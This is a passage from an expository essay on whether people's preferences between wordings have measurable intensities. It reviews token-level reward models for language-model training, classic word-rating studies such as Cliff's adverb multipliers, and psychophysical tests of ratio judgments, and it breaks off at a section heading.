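Token-level reward learning already uses a version of this fallback. A token's reward can depend on its *prefix*, which is the prompt plus everything written so far. "Sure!" may therefore get a high reward after a question about a picnic and a low one after news of a death, and this reversal is not an objection to the approach.

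The difficulty is that judgments of whole responses do not determine these rewards. Take a response of three tokens and three ways of rewarding them:

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Version 2 | 6 | −6 | 3 | 3 |
| Version 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The second token is neutral in version 1 and terrible in version 2. To get from one to the other, give each prefix a number: 0 before the response starts, 5 after the first token, −1 after the second and 0 at the end. Then add to each token's reward the number after it minus the number before it:

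- First token: 1 + (5 − 0) = 6
- Second token: 0 + (−1 − 5) = −6
- Third token: 2 + (0 − (−1)) = 3

Each number in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels from the total. The same happens in every other response, provided the function is 0 at the start and end of each. Conversely, if two sets of token rewards give every response the same total, the running sum of their differences up to each prefix is a function that is 0 at the start and end of every response. In a response of 300 tokens, 299 of the function's values can be chosen freely.

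More or better data of the same kind would not help. Even if a developer knew exactly how strongly a reader prefers every possible response to every other, all three versions would still fit, because they give the same totals. The problem would remain even if intensities exist and people can report them perfectly.

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this kind of change potential-based shaping. Shaping means giving a learner extra rewards along the way to speed up learning, but the learner may collect those rewards instead of doing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" of this sort to extra rewards that were not differences of a function of the learner's situation. Extra rewards that are such differences never change which behaviour is best. According to the paper's theorem, they are also the only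 additions guaranteed to be safe when nothing more is known about the task, apart from the changes of unit familiar from utility theory. Skalse and colleagues later worked out the full set of safe changes for any particular task. They also explained in general terms why combining different sources of data can remove some of the ambiguity in a reward. Human marking of spans, discussed in "Studies of what readers prefer within a text", is one such source.

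### How current methods settle on one set of scores

Developers who want token rewards from whole-response labels have to add an assumption that picks out one version. Version 3 in the table is the usual choice. The reward model scores the finished response, and the token that marks its end receives the whole reward. This convention is simple and keeps the response's total reward the same, but it isn't meant to measure how much each token contributed.

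#### Log-ratios from a preference-trained model

Direct preference optimization implicitly gives each token a score of β log(p/q), where q and p are the token's probabilities before and after training and β is a constant. Treating these scores as rewards assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to each response's total score, and that training has found the best model for those preferences, given the penalty for drifting from the original model. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one before and after training, which fixes the free numbers in the prefix function.

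A phrase's score depends on the original model. Suppose a reply can open only with "Sure!" or "Of course.", the rest is the same either way, and β is 1. Training raises "Sure!" from 20% to 40%, so it scores ln 2 = 0.69, while "Of course." falls from 80% to 60% and scores −0.29. The gap is 0.98. If the original model had instead used each opening half the time, the same gap would take "Sure!" from 50% to 72.7%, for a score of 0.37, and "Of course." would score −0.61. The reader's preference is identical in both cases, but the score for "Sure!" is nearly halved in the second because the original model already used it more often.

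Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, found a more practical fault. In a worked example from school mathematics, the log-ratios gave large rewards to line breaks in both the chosen and the rejected answer, and gave little weight to the sums of money that determined the answer. The credit is clearly misplaced, although this was a check by eye on a problem with a right answer and did not measure how much readers like each token.

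#### Learned value functions

Chen and colleagues instead train a separate model, Q-RM, to score each token given its prefix. Training pushes the *average* token score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one by a fixed offset. They assume that a response's value is an average over its tokens and that the best writer is almost certain of each next token. The second assumption lets them drop a term that would take a lot of computation. Their derivation illustrates the ambiguity because a token's reward includes the value of the prefix before it minus the value of the prefix after it, and these terms cancel across the response, leaving only the starting value.

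The resulting scores are meant to track the Q-function from reinforcement learning, which is the total reward expected if the writer picks this token and then continues as well as possible. A high score for "Sure!" would then mean that the best reply beginning with "Sure!" is expected to earn a high reward. A reader might dislike the word itself and still prefer the replies it leads to.

Q-RM needs no fine-grained annotation. Chen and colleagues evaluate it by using it to train language models for mathematics, reading comprehension and following instructions. Success at these tasks does not depend on whether people agree with the token scores. In mathematics, models trained with Q-RM solved 5.85 percentage points more problems at the first attempt than models trained with a whole-response reward model under one standard algorithm, and 4.70 points more under another.

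#### Sentence scores

In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) doubt that tokens are the right unit. They argue that a single token often lacks explicit meaning, and that even human annotators find it very hard to label preferences at that level. They instead score each sentence by taking the score of the response up to the end of the sentence and subtracting the score up to its start.

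Each sentence's score is again the difference between a prefix function's values after and before that sentence. If the running scores are 0, 2, 1 and 4, the three sentences get 2, −1 and 3, which sum to 4 whatever the two middle running scores are. Qiu and colleagues point out that with equal weights their model therefore reduces to an ordinary whole-response model. To prevent this, they multiply each sentence's score by a learned weight, intended to be larger where the text so far is closer in meaning to the full response. With weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the total becomes 2.1, and the middle running scores now affect it. But the training labels are still only for whole responses, and many combinations of scores and weights produce the same totals.

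Qiu and colleagues' evidence that the sentence scores make sense is one example, an answer to a student who is thinking of leaving college. The model gave high scores to two sentences of practical advice and a low score to a complaint that school is dull. Most readers would probably agree with these scores, but the researchers did not check with any. Their main experiments test whether the model picks the better of two responses and whether training with it produces better language models. On the first test, it beat a model that scores whole responses by 2.7% on average.

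#### A Bradley–Terry model at every token

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, go further and assume a preference at each token position. They compare the first tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, then the second tokens, and so on to the end of the shorter response. They then use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn each pair of token scores into the probability that the chosen response's token is preferred.

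After the first position, the two tokens being compared usually follow different prefixes. If the chosen sentence is "Take one tablet a day with food" and the rejected one is "One tablet should be ingested daily", the third step, counting words as tokens, compares "tablet" after "Take one" with "should" after "One tablet". It is unclear what a reader would be choosing between. Nguyen and colleagues address part of the problem with a correction that depends only on the two prefixes. When the chosen response is already ahead, the correction shrinks the credit given to its next token.

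Nguyen and colleagues also multiply the token probabilities to get the probability for a longer stretch. Ten tokens that each win with probability 0.9 then give the stretch a probability of only 0.35. That is a sensible probability for winning all of ten independent comparisons, but a strange one for a reader preferring the whole stretch. They do not insist on a literal reading, calling the method a "principled subsequence-level surrogate" and saying that it does not assume that better local choices are always enough. They test it on standard benchmarks and with language models as judges. On six benchmarks, a model based on Llama 3 8B averaged 70.50 with one variant of the method and 66.24 with direct preference optimization. These tests evaluate finished answers, so they do not establish whether any reader has the token preferences that the method assumes.

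### Scores that help training without describing anyone

A developer can accept all this and still keep the token scores. She might say that she only wants a language model that writes better leaflets, and that she never claimed to measure what a reader feels about "tablet".

The mathematics supports her when the redistribution cancels exactly. Each response then keeps its total reward, so each version of the language model keeps its average reward and its rank, and only the learning process changes. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that, for several reinforcement learning algorithms, a learner that receives potential-based extra rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with different estimates of how good each action is. The extra rewards can therefore speed up learning, or slow it down if someone chooses them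 badly, and even those that speed it up can describe people's preferences poorly.

Experiments support her too. Qiu and colleagues used one sentence-level model in two ways, either giving a score after each sentence or adding the scores into a single reward at the end. The language model trained on the separate scores won 55.8% of comparisons against the other, with a language model as judge. Chen and colleagues found that the whole-response reward model could predict preferences more accurately than Q-RM and still train a worse language model. If a reward model's accuracy on whole responses, which can be checked against labels, can differ from its usefulness in training, the same can surely happen with tokens, which have no labels.

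One variant of the method in *TokenRatio* scores a token by its Q-value, and the other by its advantage, which is the Q-value minus the value of the prefix. A token can be strongly positive on the first measure and negative on the second. Yet the variants had similar averages on the six benchmarks, 70.38 and 70.50 with Llama 3 8B, and 60.95 and 60.73 with Mistral 7B. Nguyen and colleagues expected near ties, since both variants estimate the same correction for differing prefixes. So we cannot infer from good results which set of scores, if either, matches a reader's preferences.

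The defence is limited because the guarantee covers only extras that cancel. Learned sentence weights and averages over length change some totals, so errors in the fragment scores can change which responses training favours. A developer can guard against that by asking people to compare the finished responses. If people prefer the new ones, she has good reason to keep the method, but their preference isn't evidence that "Sure!" is worth 0.69 to anyone.

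## Scaling experiments on words and short phrases

By 1941, psychologists were asking people to rate single words numerically. They mostly asked how favourable a word is, which would put "excellent" near one end of the scale and "unsatisfactory" near the other. The ratings were orderly, and some follow a simple equation. It is less clear how these ratings relate to preferring one wording to another.

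### Placing words on a line

In 1941 C. I. Mosier had people rate evaluative adjectives from unfavourable through neutral to favourable. Hersh and Caramazza (1976), in *A Fuzzy Set Approach to Modifiers and Vagueness in Natural Language*, call his theory probably the first significant attempt to quantify meaning. He split the meaning of a word into three parts:

M = x + i + c

Here x is constant across people and contexts, i varies with the person, and c varies with the context. In this model, context has the same effect on every word. A letter about a funeral would have to shift "Sure!" and "Of course." by the same amount, so the model can't account for the reversal between the picnic and the funeral.

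The model worked well for words and phrases rated outside any text. Mosier could give each word a position on the line, and the ratings spread around it in a bell curve. In 1955 Lyle Jones and L. L. Thurstone found much the same for words and phrases that express liking and disliking, such as a soldier might use about food. But Mosier's raters split into two clusters over "acceptable", "amazing", "normal" and "unspeakable", so the average for one of these words could fall where few raters had placed the word.

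Mosier got his positions by the method of successive intervals, which Adams and Messick (1957), in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*, set out in full. Raters sort words into ordered categories, and nobody has to assume that the categories are equally wide. The method instead uses Thurstone's assumption that impressions follow a bell curve to work out where the boundaries lie. Suppose there are four categories, with three boundaries between them, and raters sort two words like this:

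| | Below boundary 1 | Below boundary 2 | Below boundary 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "good" | 16% | 50% | 98% |
| "excellent" | 2% | 16% | 84% |

On a bell curve, about 16% of cases lie more than one standard deviation below the average, and about 98% lie below the point two standard deviations above it. The boundaries are therefore −1, 0 and 2 standard deviations from the average for "good", and −2, −1 and 1 from the average for "excellent". For both words, the third category is twice as wide as the second, and the average for "excellent" is one standard deviation above the average for "good".

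Stevens called this use of the bell curve "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales", because it produces an interval scale only by assuming the curve. Adams and Messick replied that ratings can contradict the assumption. Moving the category boundaries can always make one word's ratings fit a bell curve, but the same boundaries have to work for every word. If a third word had split 16%, 50% and 84%, the second and third categories would have had to be equally wide, and no set of boundaries would have fit all three words.

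So the assumption is testable, but the results still depend heavily on it. Adams and Messick showed that any other fixed shape of curve would also produce an interval scale, and that with no assumption about shape, every possible set of ratings fits and the scale gives only an order. When many raters sort each word once, the unit also measures how much they disagree. A wide gap therefore has the same weakness as a lopsided choice rate, because people can agree on an order without caring much about it.

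Different methods can also space the same kind of phrase differently. Geiger, in *Measuring Affective Experience*, scaled seven phrases running from "very much inferior" through "equally as good" to "very much superior", using a method that relies on how often people notice the difference between two phrases. The phrases came out close to the whole numbers from 1 to 7, with roughly equal steps. Matthews, Wright and colleagues (1978), in *The Perceived Favorableness of Selected Scale Anchors and Response Alternatives*, had 51 US Army officers and enlisted personnel rate about 140 phrases from −5 to +5, with instructions to treat the numbers as equally spaced. Here is one side of their comparative phrases:

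| Phrase | Average rating | Step from the phrase above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "the same" | 0.16 | |
| "slightly worse" | −1.22 | 1.38 |
| "much worse" | −3.29 | 2.07 |
| "very much worse" | −3.94 | 0.65 |

The order is the same as Geiger's, but the middle step is now three times as large as the last. "Worse" and "inferior" don't mean quite the same thing, and a scale that stops at −5 may compress differences between ratings near that end. Still, Geiger's results and the soldiers' ratings differ on how much bigger "much" is than "slightly".

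### Adverbs as multipliers

Mosier also had people rate adjectives preceded by adverbs such as "very" and "extremely", and found that the adverbs moved the ratings away from the neutral point. In *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components* (1955), Norman Cliff proposed that such adverbs multiply the value of the adjective, and Mosier's data supported him. There was some risk of circularity, since Cliff intended to redefine multiplying words as those that obeyed the rule. *Adverbs as Multipliers* (Cliff, 1959) provided a better test, using new ratings of 10 adverbs each combined with 15 adjectives.

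The equation is

x = c·s + K

where x is the rating of the phrase, s is the adjective's distance from the psychological neutral point, c is the adverb's multiplier and K is the place of that neutral point on the rating scale. In one of Cliff's groups of students, c was about 0.54 for "slightly", 1.25 for "very" and 1.45 for "extremely".

On a scale from 1 to 11 with its neutral point at 6, if "pleasant" is rated 8, it is 2 above neutral. The equation then predicts 1.25 × 2 + 6 = 8.5 for "very pleasant", an increase of 0.5. If "nasty" is rated 3, it is 3 below neutral, and the equation predicts 1.25 × (−3) + 6 = 2.25 for "very nasty", a decrease of 0.75.

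The neutral point need not be the middle of the printed scale, because the ratings themselves reveal it. If b is the rating of the bare adjective, then s = b − K, and the equation becomes

x = c·b + K(1 − c).

Each adverb therefore gives a straight line when we plot the ratings of its phrases against those of the bare adjectives. The lines have different slopes, but they all cross where b = K, the one rating that no adverb changes. With K at 6, for example, the line for "very" has a slope of 1.25 and an intercept of −1.5. This also explains why "unusually average" sounds odd. "Average" is close to neutral, so multiplying its distance from neutral barely changes its rating.

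Hersh and Caramazza report that the predictions were extremely accurate for all the combinations, except that K seemed to vary slightly between adjectives. Cliff later extended the work to groups overseas.

The Army ratings make it possible to try the rule on another population. Bare "acceptable" averaged 2.39 and bare "unacceptable" −2.67. Dividing the phrases' averages by these gives a multiplier for each adverb:

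| Adverb | Rating with "acceptable" | Multiplier | Rating with "unacceptable" | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "slightly" | 1.04 | 0.44 | −1.26 | 0.47 |
| "rather" | 1.94 | 0.81 | −2.02 | 0.76 |
| "quite" | 3.22 | 1.35 | −3.39 | 1.27 |
| "extremely" | 4.39 | 1.84 | −4.69 | 1.76 |

The two columns of multipliers agree well, but they would agree about as well if each adverb moved an adjective a fixed distance further from neutral. "Extremely" moves "acceptable" 2.00 further and "unacceptable" 2.02 further. Comparing two adjectives that start at nearly equal distances from neutral can't distinguish multiplying from shifting, so it matters that Cliff used fifteen adjectives.

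The fit is evidence that the ratings form an interval scale. If people had used the numbers only as ranks, with arbitrary gaps between them, there would be no reason for the ratings to fall on straight lines that meet at one point. Most changes to the numbers that preserve their order would bend the lines.

Cliff's rule fits equally well if every distance from neutral is raised to the same positive power, keeping its sign. Suppose three adjectives are 1, 2 and 3 above neutral and an adverb multiplies by 1.5, which puts the phrases at 1.5, 3 and 4.5. Squaring moves the adjectives to 1, 4 and 9 and the phrases to 2.25, 9 and 20.25, so the adverb now multiplies by 2.25. The equation still fits, but the two steps between neighboring adjectives, which were equal, are now 3 and 5. Cliff's rule therefore narrows the possibilities a great deal and gives good grounds for a real zero, but "twice as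 far apart" has no definite meaning without some independent check on spacing. The bell curve is one candidate for that check, with the weakness already described.

### Where the multipliers give out

Negation doesn't fit the rule. People who ordered words such as "probable" and "possible" by how strongly they qualify a statement put the negated versions in the same order as the originals, but further down the scale, as though negation had subtracted something from each. If "not" multiplied each word's value by a negative number, it would have reversed the order. People also judged "improbable" to be a stronger qualification than "not probable", so the form of the negation mattered too. These results may not apply to liking, because the scale runs from certain to doubtful rather than from good to bad, but they do mean that no single arithmetic rule covers all combinations of words.

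Nouwen notes in *Vacuity and competition in models of intensification* that intensifiers seem to add nothing in experiments where different people see the versions with and without them. People who rate "good" and then "very good" know that the second should be higher, but those who see only "very good" have nothing to compare it with and appear to treat it much like "good". Most readers of a leaflet also see only one version. The multipliers may therefore describe how people respond to a contrast presented by the questionnaire, which is still a fact about the language, but a weaker one than it seemed.

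An adverb can also add meaning other than intensity. Nouwen points out that "disgustingly nice" conveys some disgust, while "terribly nice" no longer conveys terror. Even adverbs whose original meanings have faded show traces of them. The strong ones, like "awfully", tend to come from negative words, and the moderate ones, like "fairly" and "pretty", from positive words.

Bennett and Goodman (2015), in *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones*, suggest that intensifiers might have no strength of their own. On their account, "very expensive" and "phenomenally expensive" have the same literal meaning: the price is above some threshold that the listener has to infer. But "phenomenally" takes more effort to say because it is longer and rarer. The listener assumes the speaker had a reason for the extra effort and infers a higher price.

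To test this, they asked 30 people online to guess the prices of a laptop, a watch and a coffee maker from descriptions that combined "expensive" with 40 different intensifiers. They excluded one person who had not followed the directions. Guesses were about 9% higher for each extra syllable in the intensifier and about 4% higher for each halving of its frequency. These effects explained only 1.5% of the variation in the guesses. Most of the variation came from differences between the people and between the objects. In a second experiment, people ranked phrases by strength, ten at a time, for "old", "expensive", "beautiful" and "tall". Length and rarity explained 18% of the variation in these rankings.

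The results are correlations, and Bennett and Goodman acknowledge that rarity could be an effect of strength. Extreme things are uncommon, so people may have less occasion to use the words for them. That explanation works less well for length. If rarity and length do contribute to strength, an adverb's multiplier depends partly on what else the speaker could have said, and will change as usage changes. "Very" was once the most common intensifier in English but has since lost ground to "really", so the multiplier that Cliff's students gave it in the 1950s may no longer be accurate.

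### Stable averages and the people behind them

Most of these results concern averages, which are very steady for word ratings. Matthews and colleagues included a few phrases twice in the same list. "Mildly acceptable" averaged 1.80 the first time and 1.69 the second, and "highly unacceptable" averaged −4.22 and −4.29.

Individuals agreed much less. "Acceptable" averaged 2.39 with a standard deviation of 1.46, and some soldiers gave it 0 while others gave it 5. With 51 raters, the standard error of the average was about 0.2, so the researchers knew the group's average quite precisely but knew very little about what any one soldier took the word to mean. Ratings of some phrases varied much less. "Totally unacceptable", for example, had a standard deviation of 0.24. Matthews and colleagues recommended using their averages to help choose answer options for questionnaires, but warned against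 using them as scores when analysing the answers.

Psychologists have since collected pleasantness ratings for nearly 14,000 English words, partly so that software can estimate the emotion in a message. The exact question seems to make little difference to the average ratings. Brown and Ure found in 1969 that ratings of goodness and pleasantness correlated at 0.96, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the average of a large sample can be stable even when people disagree, so a developer who wants to predict how a particular reader will react to a word also has to know how widely readers vary.

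The disagreement may be more than noise around a true value. Hersh and Caramazza argue that words are vague in themselves, and that a range is part of what a word like "large" means. They had people judge whether phrases such as "very small" and "sort of large" applied to squares of different sizes, and found that the judgments changed gradually with size. One person interpreted the phrases more idiomatically than the others. On this view, a single point on a line leaves out part of a word's meaning even when everyone agrees on where the point should be. *The Evaluative Lexicon* distinguishes how positive or negative an evaluation is, how extreme it is and how emotional it is. This is another reason for caution, because "useful" and "delightful" could be equally favourable and still differ in how much feeling they express.

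Some of the variation between people comes from how they use the numbers, since one rater gives fives freely and another hardly ever does. Best–worst scaling avoids this by asking annotators only to pick the most positive and the most negative of four terms. If they pick A as most positive and D as most negative from A, B, C and D, those two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, all except B against C. A term's score is the proportion of times people picked it as most positive minus the proportion of times they picked it as most negative, so a term picked as most positive in six sets out of ten and most negative in one scores 0.5.

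Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the two methods in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017). They scored the same words and phrases with both methods, then repeatedly split the annotations into random halves and checked how well the scores from the two halves matched. With the same total number of annotations, the best–worst scores were more reproducible.

This is a good reason to use the method for ranking terms, but it is little evidence about the size of the gaps between them. If annotators never disagreed, how often a term won would depend only on its place in the ranking. Adding twenty words between "good" and "excellent" would then push their scores apart, even though nobody had changed their mind about either. The scores would be perfectly reproducible, but the distance between two of them would reflect only how many terms ranked between them.

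### Judging a word and liking it

The clearest evidence that favourable meaning differs from liking comes from a mishap. Matthews and colleagues sent their questionnaire to 100 people at Fort Hood in Texas, asking them to circle the "degree of favorableness expressed by" each phrase. Of the 92 who replied, 60 appeared to have rated how much they approved of the phrase as a description instead. The researchers wrote to them again to explain that they wanted the meaning and not "your personal approval or disapproval". The final 51 sets of ratings include 32 from the first round and 19 from the second.

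Respondents could sensibly rate either a phrase's meaning or its wording, and both ratings would be numbers from −5 to +5. A soldier who thought "totally unacceptable" was a good, clear phrase could have given it −5 for its meaning or +4 for its wording, and the number would not show which he had rated. Nearly two thirds of these educated adults seem to have answered the wrong question despite written instructions.

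"Neutral" shows the opposite mismatch. Every soldier who rated it gave it exactly 0, so no phrase in the lists had a more settled meaning. Yet in an earlier study that Matthews and colleagues cite, most of the Army test officers questioned knew roughly where the word belonged on the scale but thought that nobody should use it in questionnaires, because it might mean either a middling opinion or no opinion.

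A reader of the medicine leaflet who wants to stay safe may strongly prefer "An overdose can kill" to the milder "An overdose can have undesirable outcomes", even though "kill" is a very unfavourable word. A developer who rewarded words for their favourableness would teach a language model to sound cheerful, even in warnings, where few people want it. Even if Cliff's equation held perfectly for "very dangerous", it would not show whether the leaflet should use the phrase.

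People have feelings about words themselves, and the best-known example is "moist". Thibodeau (2016) ran five experiments on the word in *A Moist Crevice for Word Aversion* and found that 10% to 20% of people are averse to it. An average would mislead here too. If 15% of readers rated "moist" at −4 and everyone else rated it at 0, the average would be −0.6, a rating that no reader gave.

People who disliked "moist" often blamed its sound. But they weren't especially bothered by similar-sounding words such as "hoist", and their aversion was more closely tied to disgust at bodily functions. So the dislike seems to come mostly from what the word brings to mind, although it looks like a pure preference for one wording over another. People also found "moist" less unpleasant alongside food words such as "cake" than alongside sexual ones.

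## Tests of whether people's numbers measure anything

Anyone who averages ratings of words assumes that the raters use numbers consistently. Psychologists have tested that assumption most thoroughly for loudness and brightness, because they can change a sound or a light by exact amounts and see how people's ratings change. Wording has no comparable physical unit, so there is less evidence about it.

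Most of the tests concern magnitude estimation, a method that Stevens promoted in the 1950s. A listener gives a reference sound any number she likes, say 10, and then gives other sounds numbers in proportion to how loud they seem. A sound that seems twice as loud gets 20. In a variant called magnitude production, the experimenter supplies the number, and the listener adjusts a sound until it seems, for example, three times as loud as the reference.

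Ellermeier and Kattner (2026) explain in *Cross-modal and intra-modal commutativity of magnitude productions* that Stevens assumed people who are asked for ratios of sensation work on a ratio scale, and that the word "three", as they use it, behaves like the number 3. An editor who asks a reader how many times better "take" is than "ingested" makes the same assumptions.

### Doubling, tripling and multiplying by six

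In 1996 the mathematical psychologist Louis Narens derived a check for each assumption. Narens (2006), in *Symmetry, direct measurement, and Torgerson's conjecture*, restates them:

- **Commutativity:** making a sound twice as loud, and then making the result three times as loud, ends at the same level as tripling first and doubling second.
- **Multiplicativity:** both of those routes end at the same level as a single adjustment to "six times as loud".

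Suppose a listener asked to make a sound "twice as loud" adjusts it until her sensation is 3 times as strong, and for "three times as loud" she makes it 5 times as strong. If she follows both instructions in sequence, her sensation ends up 15 times as strong in either order. She therefore passes the commutativity test, even though she doesn't use "twice" to mean 2 or "three times" to mean 3. Narens proved that if commutativity holds, along with some background conditions (for instance, that a bigger number word always produces a bigger adjustment), then each number word corresponds to multiplication by some constant, and loudness has a ratio scale. But the constants may differ from the numbers the words name, so the experimenter has to work them out from the data.

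To pass the multiplicativity test, this listener would also have to multiply by 15 when she heard "six times as loud". If multiplicativity holds for all the whole numbers, there is a scale on which "two" means 2, "three" means 3 and so on, and the experimenter can take people's number words at face value.

Wolfgang Ellermeier and a colleague ran the first test in 2000, asking ten people to adjust the loudness of a tone. The order of doubling and tripling made no detectable difference in 17 of 19 tests. But multiplicativity failed in 16 of those 17, because doubling and tripling in succession didn't match making the tone six times as loud in one step. One typical listener started at 40 decibels and reached 86.5 and 86.9 in two steps, depending on the order, but only 81.9 in one. For most listeners, the two-step settings were about 5 decibels higher than the one-step setting, and higher even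 than the settings for "seven times as loud". According to Narens, the two steps together raised the level about as much as an instruction to make the tone 12 times as loud would have.

Ellermeier and Kattner report that in most experiments on brightness, the size of circles and the duration of tones, people's adjustments were also orderly, but their number words didn't multiply like numbers. *Fractionation of pitch intervals* (Kattner and Ellermeier, 2014), which tested musicians and non-musicians, reports the same result.

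A harder version of the test involves two senses. In 2021 Ellermeier, Kattner and a colleague gave 20 people instructions such as to make a sound three times as loud as a light was bright, and then to go back from sound to light. Commutativity failed in seven of 40 tests, when about four failures would be expected by chance. Multiplicativity failed in 17 of 40. The sixfold adjustment tended to overshoot the combined result of the two smaller steps, whereas in the loudness experiment it had fallen short. So a researcher can't repair the numbers with one fixed correction, such as treating every "six" as a four.

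Ellermeier and Kattner repeated the comparison with 13 people. Commutativity failed in two of 26 tests within one sense, which is no more than chance would produce, and in nine of 26 across senses. The result within a sense is weaker evidence for commutativity than the low failure count suggests, because a test with too little data may miss a violation. The data favoured commutativity over a violation by odds of more than about three to one in only ten of the 26 tests within a sense and six of the 26 across senses.

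They also found that doubling and tripling a sound directly usually led to a different level from doubling and tripling it by way of a light. They explain this by proposing that people judge "three times" from an internal reference point, which shifts when the task changes from comparing sounds with sounds to comparing sounds with lights. If they are right, a reader asked how much better one greeting is than another, and then how much better one dosage instruction is than another, could use a different reference point for each question.

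### Multiplying or adding

Commutativity would also hold if people were adding instead of multiplying. Suppose "twice as loud" leads a listener to add 3 units of sensation and "three times as loud" leads her to add 5. She ends up 8 units higher whichever instruction comes first, without ever judging a ratio. More careful tests of the order can't show which operation she used, because taking logarithms turns every multiplication into an addition.

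The psychologist Sergio Masin tried to test whether people multiply or add when they judge brightness. He had people set a light to various multiples of a standard light and then rate the results. The gap between the ratings of their "twice" and their "three times" should grow as the standard gets brighter if people multiply, and stay the same if they add. For example, people who multiply would set the lights to 4 and 6 with a standard of 2, and to 8 and 12 with a standard of 4. The gap stayed nearly the same, which favours adding, provided the ratings are evenly spaced. If the ratings followed the logarithm of brightness, multiplying would also have produced constant gaps.

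Magnitude estimation also seems to introduce its own distortion. Masin, Weiss and Brancaccio (2021), in *Further evidence of the invalidity of the magnitude estimation method*, had three groups judge the brightness of a disk on a square background. One group marked a position on a line, another estimated ratios directly and the third used magnitude estimation. The disk and the background had roughly additive effects in the first two groups, but in the magnitude estimation group the effect of one grew with the level of the other. Masin and colleagues suspect the distortion comes from making people multiply and divide in their heads. An apparent interaction between two phrases in a text could have the same cause if a researcher measured it with magnitude estimation.

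For preferences, it would matter little if people were adding, because preference intensity is about differences. A person who always adds the same amount when she hears the same instruction gives the researcher a unit for measuring differences, but no evidence that one wording is twice as good as another.

### "Twice as good" may be a difference

There is more direct evidence that people answer questions about ratios and questions about differences in the same way. Whether people judge ratios or differences is an old question. In 1872 the Belgian physicist Joseph Plateau published an experiment in which eight artists each painted a grey disk midway in shade between a black one and a white one. Narens recounts that the greys came out almost identical, although the artists had worked in different light. Plateau concluded that they had matched the ratio of white to grey with the ratio of grey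 to black. The greys were also consistent with the artists having matched the differences, and Plateau conceded in a footnote that he had chosen ratios because they seemed "more rational".

When the psychologist W. R. Garner later asked 18 people to set a sound midway between two others, first by equal differences and then by equal ratios, 13 of them chose the same level both times. With real numbers, the two midpoints would differ. The midpoint between 2 and 8 is 5 by differences and 4 by ratios.

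Birnbaum (1980), in *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments*, put the idea to a stronger test. The pair 4 and 1 has a larger ratio than the pair 7 and 3 (4 against 2.33) but a smaller difference (3 against 4). If people can judge both ratios and differences, they should rank some pairs differently depending on which they are asked to judge. Birnbaum reviewed nine experiments with a variety of stimuli and found that the two rankings were essentially the same. He concluded that people compare two things by subtraction under either instruction.

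Other researchers suspected that people do judge ratios but express them in inflated numbers. They estimated that a person who says "seven times" has perceived a ratio of only about 3.8. Birnbaum calculated how the rankings would look if this were true. The predicted reordering was smaller but still easy to detect, and the data did not show it. He acknowledged that he was arguing from the absence of a difference, which no experiment can prove. A minority of people also seem to tell the two instructions apart, as five of the 18 people in Garner's study did.

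On Birnbaum's theory, the "ratio" a person reports grows roughly exponentially with the difference she perceives:

reported ratio ≈ e^(b × difference)

where b is a constant. Each doubling of the reported ratio then stands for the same additional difference. If a reader calls one wording "twice as good" as "ingested" and another "four times as good", the second is ahead of "ingested" by twice as much as the first. If she calls a third wording "eight times as good", it is ahead by three times as much. Her answers may carry good information about intervals, but an editor who reads them literally will think that the gaps are growing much faster than they are.

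The theory also explains how people can answer the question so readily even though the value of a wording has no obvious zero. They are judging the difference between two wordings, which is zero when they like both equally.

### Judging how acceptable a sentence is

In magnitude estimation, participants give a reference sentence a number and then rate other sentences in proportion to it. Linguists adopted the method after a 1996 article by Bard, Robertson and Sorace, who argued that scales with five or seven points were too coarse to measure acceptability, or how natural a sentence sounds to a native speaker.

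Keller (2003), in *A Psychophysical Law for Linguistic Judgments*, tried to show that acceptability behaves like loudness. Stevens had found that perceived loudness follows a power of physical intensity. A sentence has no physical intensity, so Keller counted the word-order rules it broke. He asked 34 native speakers of German to judge sentences that broke between zero and five of them, and the average judgments followed this curve:

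acceptability = 2.21 − 1.21 × S^0.36

where S is the number of broken rules. The first broken rule lowers acceptability by 1.21, the second by another 0.34 and the fifth by only 0.17. The curve fitted better than a straight line, with a correlation of 0.78 against 0.67 after adjusting for its extra parameter. Keller notes that some critics consider power curves flexible enough to fit almost any steady trend.

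In a second version of the equation, which gave each rule its own weight, the penalty for a fault depended on what else was wrong with the sentence. Putting the verb in the wrong place carries a penalty of 1.66 if the sentence has no other faults, but adds only 0.74 if the subject is already one position out of place. Stretching the scale would make the two penalties additive, but would require treating the estimates as ordinal.

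The larger problem is that acceptability has no natural zero, as Keller recognised, whereas loudness has silence. *Magnitude Estimation and the (non-)Linearity of Acceptability Judgments*, which reanalyses about 20 experiments, argues that participants who have to say "twice as acceptable" must invent a zero of their own. Moving the zero changes every ratio, just as the ratio of two temperatures differs between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Invented zeros should therefore make the numbers depend on the reference sentence, and results obtained with one reference sentence did fail to predict those obtained with another.

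Participants also tended to rate ungrammatical sentences below the reference sentence even when the reference was less acceptable. They seem to have used the reference partly as a boundary between good and bad sentences, which was not how they were told to use it.

Jon Sprouse then applied Narens's check to acceptability and reported in 2011 that commutativity did not hold. This is a worse result than the one for loudness, where listeners' number words don't multiply properly but a researcher can replace them with better constants. When commutativity fails, no set of constants works, because the effect of "twice" depends on what came before it. The failure is evidence against people's ability to report ratios of acceptability, but sentences might still differ in acceptability by definite amounts that some other method could recover.

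### Simpler questions do as well or better

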